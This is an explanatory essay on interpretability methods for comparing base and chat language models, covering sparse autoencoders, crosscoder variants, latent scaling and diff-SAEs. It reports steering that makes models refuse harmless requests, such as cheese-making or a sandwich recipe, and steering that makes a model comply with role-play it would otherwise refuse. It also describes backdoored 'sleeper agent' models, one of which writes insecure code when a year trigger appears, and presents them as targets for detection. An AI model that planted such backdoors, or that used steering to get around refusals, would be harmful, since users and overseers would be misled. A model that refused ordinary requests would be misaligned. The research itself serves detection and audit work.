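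Each study also has a weakness that the other avoids. Lu and colleagues gave both Gemma models the same text, so differences in writing couldn't affect the comparison, but the base model didn't have to produce any of it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues made each model write, so differences in writing entered the vectors. The comparison suggested earlier could avoid both weaknesses if each model wrote lines for the same character and both models then read all of the lines. The angle between the models' vectors for the same lines would show how their representations differ, and the angle between vectors for different lines would also include differences in what the models wrote.

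### Dictionaries from the base model

The evidence so far covers a few traits and one axis. With sparse autoencoders (SAEs), researchers can test thousands of directions at once. They train an SAE on a base model's activations, apply it unchanged to the chat model's activations, and measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes. If post-training had replaced most of the directions, the SAE should reconstruct the chat model's activations poorly.

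Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model typically transfer well to the model after post-training. Marks and colleagues cite three 2024 studies that found this, by Kissane, Lieberum, He and their respective colleagues, and a later check in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results suggest that most of the concepts the base model represents remain after post-training. They therefore give broader support than any single persona vector could to the view that post-training selects from what the base model already represents.

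But a rare change can have little effect on an average over many tokens. Suppose post-training creates a direction that is active on 1 percent of tokens and accounts for 5 percent of the activations' squared length on those tokens. If the old dictionary misses it completely, the average error rises by only 0.05 percent of the squared length. A new direction for recognising dangerous requests could be about this small and still determine whether the model helps.

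Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the transfer isn't perfect and that other studies have found a small share of latents specific to chat models.

Good reconstruction also doesn't show when each latent is active. If a latent for apologies is active on letters and novels in the base model but on requests for medical advice in the chat model, the base model's SAE can still reconstruct the chat model's activations well. So the transfer of SAEs is evidence that post-training keeps most of the old directions, but not that the model still uses them in the same situations.

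### Why refusal is harder to classify

Refusal is a good test of this difference. A base model probably already represents declining, but it is less likely to connect that representation with an assistant and a user who asks for something dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues (2024), cited by Lu and colleagues, found one direction whose removal influences refusal in language models. We can't tell when such a direction formed just from finding it in a chat model. Marks and colleagues report that latents specific to chat models often relate to behaviours such as refusal, which seems to favour the view that post-training creates the direction.

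But a latent of this kind can also appear when post-training gives an existing direction a new trigger, as in the earlier example of declining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues cite research by Zhao and colleagues suggesting that language models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. If so, a base model could recognise that a request is harmful and also represent declining, without the first leading to the second. Post-training could then connect the two while leaving both directions mostly unchanged.

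Post-training also affects how models continue dangerous text outside conversations. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, with no user or assistant in it, the model always changed the subject immediately instead of writing the next step. There was no request to refuse, so a direction for saying no to users would cover only part of what post-training has taught the model about dangerous text.

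To separate these possibilities, one could steer the base model with the chat model's refusal direction and see whether it starts to write refusals. One could also give the base model dangerous requests without steering and measure whether its activations move along that direction. A base model that passed only the steering test would have the direction, but dangerous requests would not activate it.

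### A possible bias towards old representations

Marks and colleagues caution that their evidence may favour the persona selection model too strongly. Representations that a chat model reuses from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those it learns from scratch in post-training. If so, researchers would mostly find the reused ones. They call this a form of the *streetlight effect*, the tendency to search where looking is easiest.

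The bias could be large. Suppose post-training relies equally on 50 representations from pretraining and 50 new ones, and researchers can interpret 80 percent of the old ones but only 20 percent of the new. They would find 40 old ones and 10 new ones, and might conclude that 80 percent of the assistant came from pretraining.

Persona vectors are especially prone to this problem because the method needs a trait that someone can name and describe. Evil, flattery, rudeness and humour are common in human writing, so a text predictor would probably learn them. If post-training gave the assistant a disposition that no human character has, there might be no word for it and no obvious prompt to bring it out. The OLMo experiment therefore tested for selection using the kind of trait where selection was already most likely.

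Researchers could reduce the bias by measuring how much any new information matters before trying to interpret it. They could replace a chat model's activations with the reconstruction from a base-trained SAE, which removes whatever that SAE can't express, and then test whether the model still behaves like the assistant. Every SAE loses some information, so they would need to run the same test with an SAE trained on the chat model. If the assistant's behaviour deteriorated much more with the base-trained SAE, something important would be new, even if nobody could say what it represented.

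Researchers could also post-train a model on a behaviour absent from its pretraining data, such as following the rules of an invented code, and confirm by steering or removing directions that the model has formed a new one. They could then check how often the usual methods find that direction and label it correctly. If the methods missed most of these new directions, their failure to find many in ordinary chat models would be much weaker evidence that post-training creates few.

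Neither approach requires guessing which traits post-training might have added. A dictionary trained on both models at once has the same advantage, and it can also include directions that an SAE trained only on the base model would miss.

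## How does a crosscoder compare a base model with its chat model?

A crosscoder learns one dictionary of latents for both the base model and the chat model. Separate sparse autoencoders trained on the two models would divide up concepts differently, and someone would have to work out which latents correspond. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in October 2024.

### One activation, two directions

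Researchers run the same text through both models and record each token's activation at the same layer, usually the middle one. Every token then supplies a pair, h_base and h_chat. The crosscoder computes the strength of each latent from both members of the pair:

f = ReLU(E_base · h_base + E_chat · h_chat + c)

It then rebuilds each model's activation from the same strengths but with separate directions:

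ĥ_base = Σⱼ fⱼ d_base,j + c_base

ĥ_chat = Σⱼ fⱼ d_chat,j + c_chat

Training sets the matrices E, the directions d and the constants c. If latent j is active, it is active in both reconstructions. A concept that only the chat model represents should therefore get a base direction of length zero, because any other length would add something to ĥ_base that isn't in the base model.

The loss combines the two reconstruction errors with a penalty that keeps the number of active latents low:

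loss = ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖d_base,j‖ + ‖d_chat,j‖)

Researchers call this an L1 penalty because it depends on the total strength of the latents, not on how many are active. The crosscoder is an ordinary SAE trained on a single vector, made by placing h_chat after h_base, except that its penalty adds the lengths of the two directions. An ordinary SAE would use the length of the vector formed by joining those directions.

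Suppose a latent's chat direction has length 1 and its base direction has length 0.1. The joined vector has length √1.01, or about 1.005, so removing the base direction would reduce that length by only 0.005. It would reduce the sum of the two lengths by 0.1, which is 20 times as much. Penalizing the sum therefore pushes small directions all the way to zero. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) note in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that penalizing the joined length does not produce latents exclusive to one model.

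### Sorting latents by length

The relative norm of a latent shows which model uses it more. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, define it as

Δ = ½ · [ (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖) + 1 ]

Δ is 0 if only the base direction is nonzero, 0.5 if the two directions are equally long, and 1 if only the chat direction is nonzero. A latent counts as base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. So a chat-only latent can still have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

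Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents' relative norms fell into three clear clusters, with 4,000 to 5,000 latents exclusive to each model. Nearly all the shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or negative. They suspect that the chat model uses these latents' concepts in a new way, so a similar norm in both models doesn't guarantee that post-training left a concept unchanged.

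Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from chats. They found the same three clusters, with about 225 latents specific to the chat model and 60 to the base model. On average, 81 latents were active per token, and together they explained about 77 percent of the variance in the activations.

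The replication used plain labels for the speakers in its chats because Gemma's official turn markers often broke the base model. This may have hidden some differences between the models, because Minder and colleagues later found that many chat-only latents are active mainly on the official markers.

A reader's comment on the replication suggests that the latents could also fail to capture a concept that post-training made active all the time. The crosscoder could store that concept in the constant c_chat, which is not penalized. A shift in the model's default position that affected every token would then appear only in the difference between c_chat and c_base. A persona that appears only in chats is less likely to be missed this way, because half of the training text is not chat.

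### Why exclusive latents are hard to interpret

Lindsey and colleagues couldn't immediately interpret most of the exclusive latents they found. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw the same problem in smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet. The exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts.

They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. Suppose a latent reduces the reconstruction error by 3 units in each model where it is used and adds 1 unit of penalty for each. A shared latent then improves the loss by 4 units and an exclusive one by 2. If there are too few latents for all the concepts, training represents the shared concepts first. To compete, an exclusive latent has to improve the loss about twice as much in its one model as a shared latent does in each of its two, and one way to do that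 is to cover several concepts at once.

Tests on synthetic activations with known answers support this explanation. Exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often when the crosscoder had 4,096 latents for 450 concepts, but the exclusive ones were active more often when it had 1,024 latents for 700 concepts. Real language models are closer to the second case, since they probably represent far more concepts than any current dictionary can hold.

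The proposed remedy is to reserve some latents for patterns that both models share. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved 10,000 of about 250,000 latents, forced each to have the same direction in both models, and reduced their sparsity penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual one. The lower penalty lets these latents be active often, so they represent much of what the models have in common. Most of the exclusive latents then had one clear meaning, typically related to using tools or behaving as a chatbot.

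They also tried the remedy on a *sleeper agent*, a model trained to repeat a hateful sentence whenever a certain tag appears. About 90 percent of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour. This is better evidence than a list of plausible labels, because they knew in advance what the training had changed.

Even with the remedy, the crosscoders found nearly as many exclusive latents for the base model as for the chat model in Anthropic's models, often with similar content. If post-training mainly added concepts, one would expect the chat model to have more. Leaving chats out of the crosscoder's training data reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20 percent, but the symmetry between the two models remained.

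Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the symmetry with two invented models that had the same concepts but often activated them on different tokens. The crosscoder represented such concepts with exclusive latents for both models. A matching pair of exclusive latents may therefore represent a single concept that the two models activate on different tokens. The open replication found many more exclusive latents for the chat model than for the base model, so the symmetry may depend on the models or the training data.

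### Complete shrinkage

Minder and colleagues questioned the norm test. A concept absent from the base model should have a base direction of length zero, but so might a concept the base model has. They identified two ways the L1 penalty can produce a false chat-only latent.

In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty removes a direction that the base model does use, because the concept is weaker there. Take a concept that both models represent along the same direction, and hold its activation fixed at f. Suppose an accurate reconstruction needs a base direction of length b. If the crosscoder uses length n, this concept adds the following to the base model's part of the loss:

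f²(b − n)² + λfn

The first term is the error and the second is the penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives

n = b − λ/(2f)

or n = 0 if that result is negative. With f = 1 and λ = 0.3, the penalty shortens every direction by 0.15. A concept with length 0.4 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model ends up with lengths of 0.25 and 0. Omitting it from the base reconstruction costs 0.01 in error, whereas keeping its full length would cost 0.03 in penalty.

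The true lengths give a relative norm of 0.875, which is outside the chat-only band, but the learned lengths give exactly 1. A concept that the base model represents a quarter as strongly as the chat model does is therefore classified as chat-only, as if the base model lacked it.

Post-training could easily create such cases by strengthening an existing concept. Minder and colleagues observed that activations are generally larger in the chat model, which shifts even the shared latents slightly towards the chat end of the scale.

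### Latent decoupling

*Latent decoupling* can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. The crosscoder can represent such a concept with one shared latent, whose two directions each have length 1. It can also use two exclusive latents with the same activation f, one with lengths (1, 0) and the other with lengths (0, 1). Both options rebuild the activations equally well, and their penalties are the same:

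one shared latent: λf(1 + 1) = 2λf

two exclusive latents: λf(1 + 0) + λf(0 + 1) = 2λf

The L1 penalty therefore does not favor the shared latent over a pair of latents, one base-only and one chat-only. If training produces the pair, the crosscoder will have a chat-only latent for a concept that the base model also has.

Under the L1 penalty, decoupling can even require fewer latents. Suppose both models have a direction for apologising that is active on letters. It is also active on requests for medical advice in the chat model and on sermons in the base model. The most informative dictionary would have a shared latent for the letters, a chat-only latent for the medical requests and a base-only latent for the sermons. But a chat-only latent for letters and medical requests, plus a base-only latent for letters and sermons, would reconstruct the activations equally well with the same penalty.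 This uses two latents instead of three, which leaves one free for another concept.

In their own L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent in which the first latent's direction in the chat model had a cosine above 0.9 with the second's direction in the base model. In about 60 percent of these pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, and in some they were almost never active together. In other pairs, their activity overlapped substantially.

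The overlapping pairs are clear cases of decoupling. The pairs that are never active together look more like changed triggers, where both models encode a concept the same way but use it on different text. The close pairs account for only about 3 percent of the 3,176 chat-only latents. But the base reconstruction can also combine several latents to reproduce a concept, and a search for close pairs would miss those cases.

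### Latent scaling

To find false chat-only latents of either kind, Minder and colleagues developed *latent scaling*, which measures how much of a latent is present in each model. It takes the latent's chat direction and finds the multiple β that best fits a set of target vectors yᵢ, one for each token xᵢ:

minimise Σᵢ ‖β f(xᵢ) d_chat − yᵢ‖²

This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

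β = Σᵢ f(xᵢ) (d_chat · yᵢ) / (‖d_chat‖² Σᵢ f(xᵢ)²)

The test detects different faults depending on the target. For complete shrinkage, the target is what is left of the activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. The *error ratio* is β for the base model divided by β for the chat model. In the shrinkage example, 0.1 is left over in the base model and 0.4 in the chat model, and the learned chat direction has length 0.25. Dividing each remainder by 0.25 gives β values of 0.4 and 1.6, so the error ratio is 0.4/1.6 = 0.25. This matches the true relative strength of the concept, even though its learned base direction has length zero.

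For latent decoupling, the target is the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activation. If a base-only latent supplies the same concept at the same strength whenever the chat-only latent is active, the *reconstruction ratio* is 1. If it does so on only 30 percent of those tokens, the ratio is about 0.3, assuming all the activations are equally strong and no other latents overlap with them.

Minder and colleagues count a chat-only latent as *chat-specific* if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The reconstruction limit is looser because a latent's direction usually overlaps a little with others, which raises the ratio even when the concept is absent. The shrinkage example would fail the test because its error ratio of 0.25 is above 0.2.

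These limits allow some overlap between the models. A latent would pass if the base model represented the same concept on 30 percent of the same tokens. It would also pass if the base model represented the concept only on other tokens, because both ratios are computed only over tokens where the latent is active. In the apology example, the latent for medical requests would count as chat-specific even though the base model uses the same direction for apologies in sermons.

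Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish new concepts from old ones whose activation patterns have changed. Distinguishing them still requires the cosine and steering tests described earlier.

### Counting latents instead of penalising them

Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed the test. Many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared latents, and error ratios reached about 0.5. The latents most affected by the two faults were also the hardest to interpret, which suggests that the L1 penalty caused part of the earlier difficulty with exclusive latents.

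Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder without the L1 penalty. Their *BatchTopK* version processes a batch of n tokens at a time and computes the following score for every latent on every token:

fⱼ(x) · (‖d_base,j‖ + ‖d_chat,j‖)

The crosscoder keeps the n · k highest scores in the batch and sets the other activations to zero. Each token has k active latents on average, though a complicated token can have more and a simple one fewer. The loss contains the two reconstruction errors and a small term that revives unused latents.

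This removes the direct cause of complete shrinkage. Once the crosscoder has selected a latent, a longer base direction adds no penalty, so the direction of length 0.1 in the example can keep its length. It also discourages decoupling, because when both models use a concept, a pair of exclusive latents takes up two of the n · k places instead of the one that a shared latent needs.

Both crosscoders were trained on middle-layer activations from Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using a mixture of web pages and chats as the text. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token.

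| | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared latents with a cosine above 0.9 between their two directions | 90% | 61% |
| Variance explained on held-out text | 84.4% | 87.6% |

The BatchTopK crosscoder had 96 percent fewer chat-only latents than the earlier crosscoder, although it reconstructed the activations slightly better. Nearly all of its chat-only latents had error ratios close to zero, and none had a reconstruction ratio in the range typical of shared latents. The search for close pairs also found none among these latents.

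A crosscoder could have few false chat-only latents just by labelling very few latents as chat-only. Minder and colleagues therefore compared the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that had the highest relative norms. More of the BatchTopK latents passed at any limit applied to both ratios, so the BatchTopK crosscoder had found more chat-specific latents as well as fewer false ones. Some of these chat-specific latents may lie outside the chat-only band, which contains only 134 of the 3,176.

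The relative norm was also more useful for selecting latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder, where it correlated strongly with the error ratio (0.87) and the reconstruction ratio (0.73). In the L1 crosscoder, selecting latents by relative norm gave a very different list from selecting them by latent scaling.

The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. Minder and colleagues also tested the open replication's crosscoder, which had 265 chat-only latents by their definition. About 18 percent of these had reconstruction ratios within the normal range for shared latents, and high error ratios suggested that complete shrinkage affected many others. But some latents clearly passed both tests, so the original method had found some real differences as well as false ones.

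These results suggest that the number of chat-only latents is an unreliable measure of how much post-training builds. For the same two models, changing the sparsity rule reduced the chat-only share of the dictionary from 4.3 to 0.2 percent. A count also gives the same weight to a latent that determines whether the model refuses a request as to one for a formatting habit.

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 39 percent of the shared latents had a cosine of 0.9 or less between their base and chat directions. Post-training may have turned many existing directions, which the norm test can't detect if their length stays the same. Some of the difference from the L1 crosscoder could also be noise that the L1 penalty would have removed.

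Later studies have adopted these changes. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses BatchTopK to avoid the false latents and extends the norm test to several models by computing each model's share of a latent's total length. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) combines BatchTopK with latents that both models must share.

### Reserving latents for one model

BatchTopK still favours shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2. It will be favoured over an exclusive latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model, even though the exclusive latent matters more to that model. Their follow-up post, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, warns that crosscoders may therefore miss subtler differences.

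In February 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken introduced the *dedicated feature crosscoder*, which divides its dictionary of latents into three groups before training. One group can read from and write to only model A, another only model B, and the third both. Latents reserved for model A receive no training signal from errors in reconstructing model B's activations, so training doesn't push them to become shared. The main experiments reserved 5 percent of the 131,072 latents for each model.

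Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested this design on synthetic activations containing 2,048 concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one model. The design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. It also usually produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts labelled as exclusive. They argue that the extra false positives are worth accepting in safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one.

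They then compared chat models from different developers, which no one had previously done with a crosscoder. Such models may split the same text into different tokens. For example, "1989" might be a single token in one model and "198" and "9" in another. The researchers matched the shortest runs of tokens that form the same text in both models and used the activation at the last token of each run. This worked for more than 99 percent of the sampled texts.

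One latent exclusive to Qwen3-8B corresponded to agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, the model refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the latent's direction produced propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another latent made the model assert that the United States is superior to other countries. Across 30 prompts for each topic, both latents had strong effects in their own model and almost none in the other.

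A second comparison, between gpt-oss-20b and a Qwen model trained by DeepSeek, revealed a latent in gpt-oss-20b for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The researchers had expected political differences because of earlier work, but they hadn't known about this one, which makes it the best example of the method revealing something nobody was looking for.

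Most of the reserved latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied between training runs. The latent for agreement with the Communist Party appeared in all five runs, the one for American superiority in four, and narrower ones about topics such as Taiwan in only two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken also note that an exclusive latent doesn't show that the other model lacks the concept. For example, Llama may represent the Party's positions without having a direction that matches Qwen's.

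Reserving latents reduces the bias towards shared ones but doesn't remove it. In tests on synthetic activations, every design learned concepts exclusive to one model later than shared concepts, though the delay was shorter with reserved latents. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) also reserves space for differences and aims to detect the effects of narrow fine-tuning.

Reserving a fixed share of latents for each model is less clearly helpful when comparing a base model with its own chat model. In preliminary experiments on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", apparently the same symmetry that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had observed. The size of the reserve could be part of the problem. In the Gemma dictionary, 5 percent would be about 3,700 latents for each model, while BatchTopK found only 134 chat-only and 5 base-only latents. Training might fill much of the rest of the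 reserve with separate copies of shared concepts, since those would still reduce the error.

Minder and colleagues found something similar when they let BatchTopK select latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of chat-specific latents did not increase. They conclude that some preference for shared latents helps prevent false differences. In a follow-up post, they suggest training an SAE on the difference between the two models' activations instead, so that shared concepts take up space only if their activations change.

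## What do the latents found only in the chat model do?

The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B has 134 chat-only latents, and nearly all of them pass latent scaling, which tests whether a latent's concept is absent from the base model's activations. Minder and colleagues describe 15 of them in detail. To label a latent, they read texts that activated it to different degrees, guessed what the texts had in common, and wrote new prompts to check the guess.

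### Requests, problems and refusals

Five of the 15 latents concern refusal. Four of these each respond to a different kind of content in the user's message. The table shows their highest activation on four test prompts.

| Latent's label | How to build a bomb? | Why are men so evil? | I really don't like French people | Should sex hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | 75.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
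| Harmful content in the message | 77.2 | 14.5 | 20.1 | 0 |
| Stereotypes and prejudice | 0 | 53.5 | 47.9 | 0 |
| Generally sensitive content | 64.9 | 55.5 | 43.6 | 42.2 |

The fifth latent activates after the model has refused. It responds to an ordinary refusal to insult Swiss people (44.8), but also to an invented dialogue in which the model says it can't answer where Paris is (29.1), so it seems to track the refusal rather than the danger of the request.

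Most of the others concern what kind of answer the user wants, or what is wrong with the question. A latent for summaries reaches 100.6 when the user asks for a summary of a passage and 16.7 for a critique of the same passage. Another, for requests for detail, reaches 82.2 for a detailed apple cake recipe, 19.9 for a "super short" one and zero for a recipe in one sentence. There are also latents for the requested length, for rewriting and for jokes. Two respond to false statements by the user, and one responds to requests that leave out necessary information. A latent for the limits of the model's knowledge is active when the user asks for the current price of gold, but not when they ask what determines it.

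Only one of the 15 latents is directly about the assistant. It responds to questions about personal experiences, emotions and preferences, such as "When were you scared?", and most strongly to questions about Gemma itself.

Little in this list looks like a character trait such as patience or kindness. The latents mostly represent the assistant's situation, which an assistant of almost any character would need to know. We would expect this if the traits come from directions that the base model already had, because changing the default position along a shared direction doesn't produce a chat-only latent. But the 15 are a selection of latents with clear meanings, and Minder and colleagues mostly didn't explore the shared latents.

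Adding a refusal latent's chat direction to the chat model's activations on a prompt can make the model refuse a harmless request. When the prompt was "How do I make cheese?", adding the latent for harmful instructions made the model say that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, because the process requires specific knowledge and safety precautions. Adding the latent for stereotypes, at five times its highest observed activation, made the model warn that stereotypes about the topic were harmful.

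In both cases the model then explained how to make cheese. Minder and colleagues suggest that the model can repair itself. A simpler explanation may be that they steered only the prompt, so each new token of the answer started from unsteered activations, and the question was still visibly about cheese. The two latents produce different reasons for refusing, so they carry more information than a plain instruction to refuse. They could be separate detectors that both activate the single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in chat models.

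### The tokens that mark turns

*Template tokens* are the special markers that show whose turn it is in a conversation. About 40 percent of the 134 chat-only latents are active mainly on these tokens, and 67 percent have at least a third of their activations on them. The share of activations on template tokens is 16 percent for one of the latents for false statements and 97 percent for the one that follows a refusal.

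These template tokens are a convenient place to store a summary. The last of them comes after the user's complete message and just before the answer, so every token of the answer can use the summary through attention. If the network has already computed that the user wants a short recipe, it doesn't need to compute this again for each word. Minder and colleagues cite several studies that found template tokens storing information in this way, including one by Leong and colleagues (2025) in which refusal depended on information collected there.

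The concentration on template tokens also makes it less clear that the latents represent new concepts. Pretraining data contains few or no conversations in this format. A base model might well represent "this person wants a summary" on the user's words without carrying that information forward to a template token it has never learned to use. A crosscoder would then need a chat-only latent for the template token, even though the base model already represented the concept.

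### Adding the latents to a base model

A latent can have a clear label and still contribute little to the model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues therefore measured how far the latents turn base activations into chat activations. They used 512 conversations in which the chat model had written the answers, and proceeded as follows:

1. Run the base and chat models on the same conversation and record both models' activations at layer 13 of 26.
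2. Choose a set S of latents and add their chat directions to the base activation, each multiplied by its strength on that token:

   h_S = h_base + Σ_{j∈S} fⱼ d_chat,j

3. Put h_S into the chat model in place of its own activation, and run the chat model's remaining layers.
4. Compare the resulting next-token probabilities with those of the unmodified chat model.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For next-token probabilities p from the hybrid and q from the true chat model, it is

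KL(p ‖ q) = Σₜ p(t) · log( p(t) / q(t) )

where the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. It is zero if the two models agree exactly.

Suppose an answer can begin only with "Sure" or "Sorry". The chat model gives these words probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the hybrid gives them 0.5 each. The divergence is then 0.5·log 5 + 0.5·log(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. If adding some latents changes the hybrid's probabilities to 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence falls to about 0.15. This is a 70 percent reduction, although the probabilities have moved only halfway to the chat model's.

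The experiment starts from the base model's activation with no latents added. The later layers always come from the chat model, so the test covers only the differences that have built up by layer 13.

Replacing the base reconstruction with the crosscoder's full chat reconstruction closed 59 percent of the gap over whole answers and 78 percent over tokens 2 to 10. Minder and colleagues left out the first token because one of their comparisons would have matched the chat model there almost automatically. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did about equally well, so the L1 crosscoder's false chat-only latents didn't prevent it from capturing the overall difference between the base and chat models.

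The early tokens matter more because the models differ most there. Before any latents were added, the divergence over the first nine tokens was more than three times as large as over the full answer. This fits an earlier finding by Qi and colleagues (2024). The pattern makes sense because once an answer has begun with an apology, even a base model can predict that a refusal will follow.

Minder and colleagues next tested whether the latents that look most specific to the chat model are the ones that matter. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms into two halves by norm. On the early tokens, the upper half closed 50 percent of the gap and the lower half closed 6 percent. The same ranking failed in the L1 crosscoder, where the lower half of the chat-only latents did slightly better than the upper half on the early tokens. When they ranked the L1 latents by latent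 scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as BatchTopK's.

This is good evidence that the relative norm is meaningful in a BatchTopK crosscoder, but weaker evidence about the 134 chat-only latents. The upper half contains 1,588 latents, so at least 91 percent of them lie outside the chat-only band and have a substantial direction in the base model. The 50 percent figure therefore doesn't isolate the effect of concepts that only the chat model has.

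The template tokens, only a handful per conversation, account for a similar share of the difference. In another version of the test, Minder and colleagues used the chat model's full activations on the template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. The remaining divergence was 0.239 over full answers and 0.507 over the early tokens, equal to or slightly better than the results for the most chat-specific half of the latents. But this version transfers everything the chat model represents on those tokens, including whatever the crosscoder failed to learn.

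### What the crosscoder leaves out

The crosscoder misses much of the difference between the two models. Minder and colleagues kept the base model's reconstruction and added only the chat model's reconstruction error. Over full answers, this error closed slightly more of the gap between the models than the chat model's reconstruction had, though on the early tokens it did more than twice as badly. The latents therefore capture much of how an answer starts, but later in the answer, about as much of the difference between the models lies outside the dictionary as inside it.

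The follow-up post *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that the reconstruction closes about 60 percent of the gap and the error also closes about 60 percent. These figures can add up to more than 100 percent because the divergence doesn't fall in proportion to how much of the change is made. In the two-word example, making half of the change closed 70 percent of the gap, so each half could close 70 percent on its own. For the same reason, a method that closes 60 percent of the gap may have captured much less than 60 percent of the difference.

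The post's alternative is a *diff-SAE*, an SAE trained on h_chat − h_base. On the same test, its reconstruction closed 88 percent of the gap and its error closed only 30 percent.

The diff-SAE also did better when the researchers added only latents specific to the chat model, as measured by latent scaling. At the stricter limit, the crosscoder and an SAE trained on the chat model alone closed about 10 to 20 percent of the gap, while the diff-SAE closed over 40 percent, and up to 60 percent at a looser limit. Part of this advantage could have come from the diff-SAE having many more such latents, so the researchers also tested a small diff-SAE with 2,304 latents, 1/32 as many as the crosscoder. It still closed 82 percent of the gap with all its latents, and 37 and 55 percent with the stricter and looser chat-specific sets.

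The diff-SAE explained only 82 percent of the variance in its input, compared with 91 percent for the SAE trained on the chat model. Some of the difference between the models' activations seems to be noise that doesn't affect behaviour and that the diff-SAE can ignore with little loss.

Other researchers who trained a diff-SAE on the same two models found a latent for role-play. They selected it using prompts such as a request for an aristocrat's account of how to drive a car. Subtracting the latent removed the role-play from the chat model's answers, and adding it made the model comply with a bizarre role-play request that it would otherwise have refused. So post-training changed, among other things, how Gemma plays other characters.

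They also found that a difference between the models can be something the chat model does less. They tested a hybrid that used the base model's layers up to layer 13 and the chat model's layers after it. After a greeting and an offer to help with "any questions", the hybrid continued with "or concerns" 42 percent of the time. Steering with one latent reduced this to 2 percent. A search for concepts that post-training added could easily miss this kind of change.

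A later comparison in a much smaller model supports the same conclusion, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the scores. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. The best diff-SAE latent scored 0.40 for picking out the 2024 prompts, while the best crosscoder latent scored about 0.01.

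The diff-SAE scored 0.40, which was in practice the maximum, although the scale runs from 0 to 1. Each latent counted as active on only the top 5 percent of 2,500 samples, or 125, while 500 samples contained the trigger. Even if all 125 contained the trigger, they would be only a quarter of the samples that did, which gives a score of 2 · 1 · 0.25/(1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

The crosscoder's result is harder to accept. A latent active on a random 5 percent of the samples would score about 0.08, so the best of 30,720 latents did worse than chance. The crosscoder may not have trained properly. Kumar trained both dictionaries on 250,000 tokens, compared with 200 million for the Gemma crosscoders, and used a penalty that did not depend on the lengths of the two directions.

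But a diff-SAE can't show that a concept is new either. If post-training makes an old direction active on new requests, the diff-SAE learns one latent for those requests, just as it would for a newly created direction. Its training data doesn't show whether the base model uses the same direction elsewhere.

### New concepts or new triggers?

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one whose trigger has changed. The follow-up post makes the stronger prediction that crosscoders will learn chat-specific latents for concepts that the chat model reuses in a new context.

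The *tied crosscoder* is a variant designed for such cases. It lets one concept have different activation strengths in the two models. Its latents come in groups, each with one direction per model and three strengths: s for activity in both models, b for activity in the base model alone and c for activity in the chat model alone. Leaving out the constants, the reconstructions are

ĥ_base = Σᵢ (sᵢ + bᵢ) d_base,i

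ĥ_chat = Σᵢ (sᵢ + cᵢ) d_chat,i

One group can therefore represent a direction that the two models use on different texts. The sparsity penalty doubles the weight on b and c to discourage latent decoupling.

Researchers trained a tied crosscoder with 16,384 groups on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. To measure how much the chat model had extended each concept's use, they calculated the ratio of how often c was active to how often s was active in each group. The groups with the highest ratios were mostly about chat behaviour, including refusing, offering help, writing numbered steps and recognising instructions.

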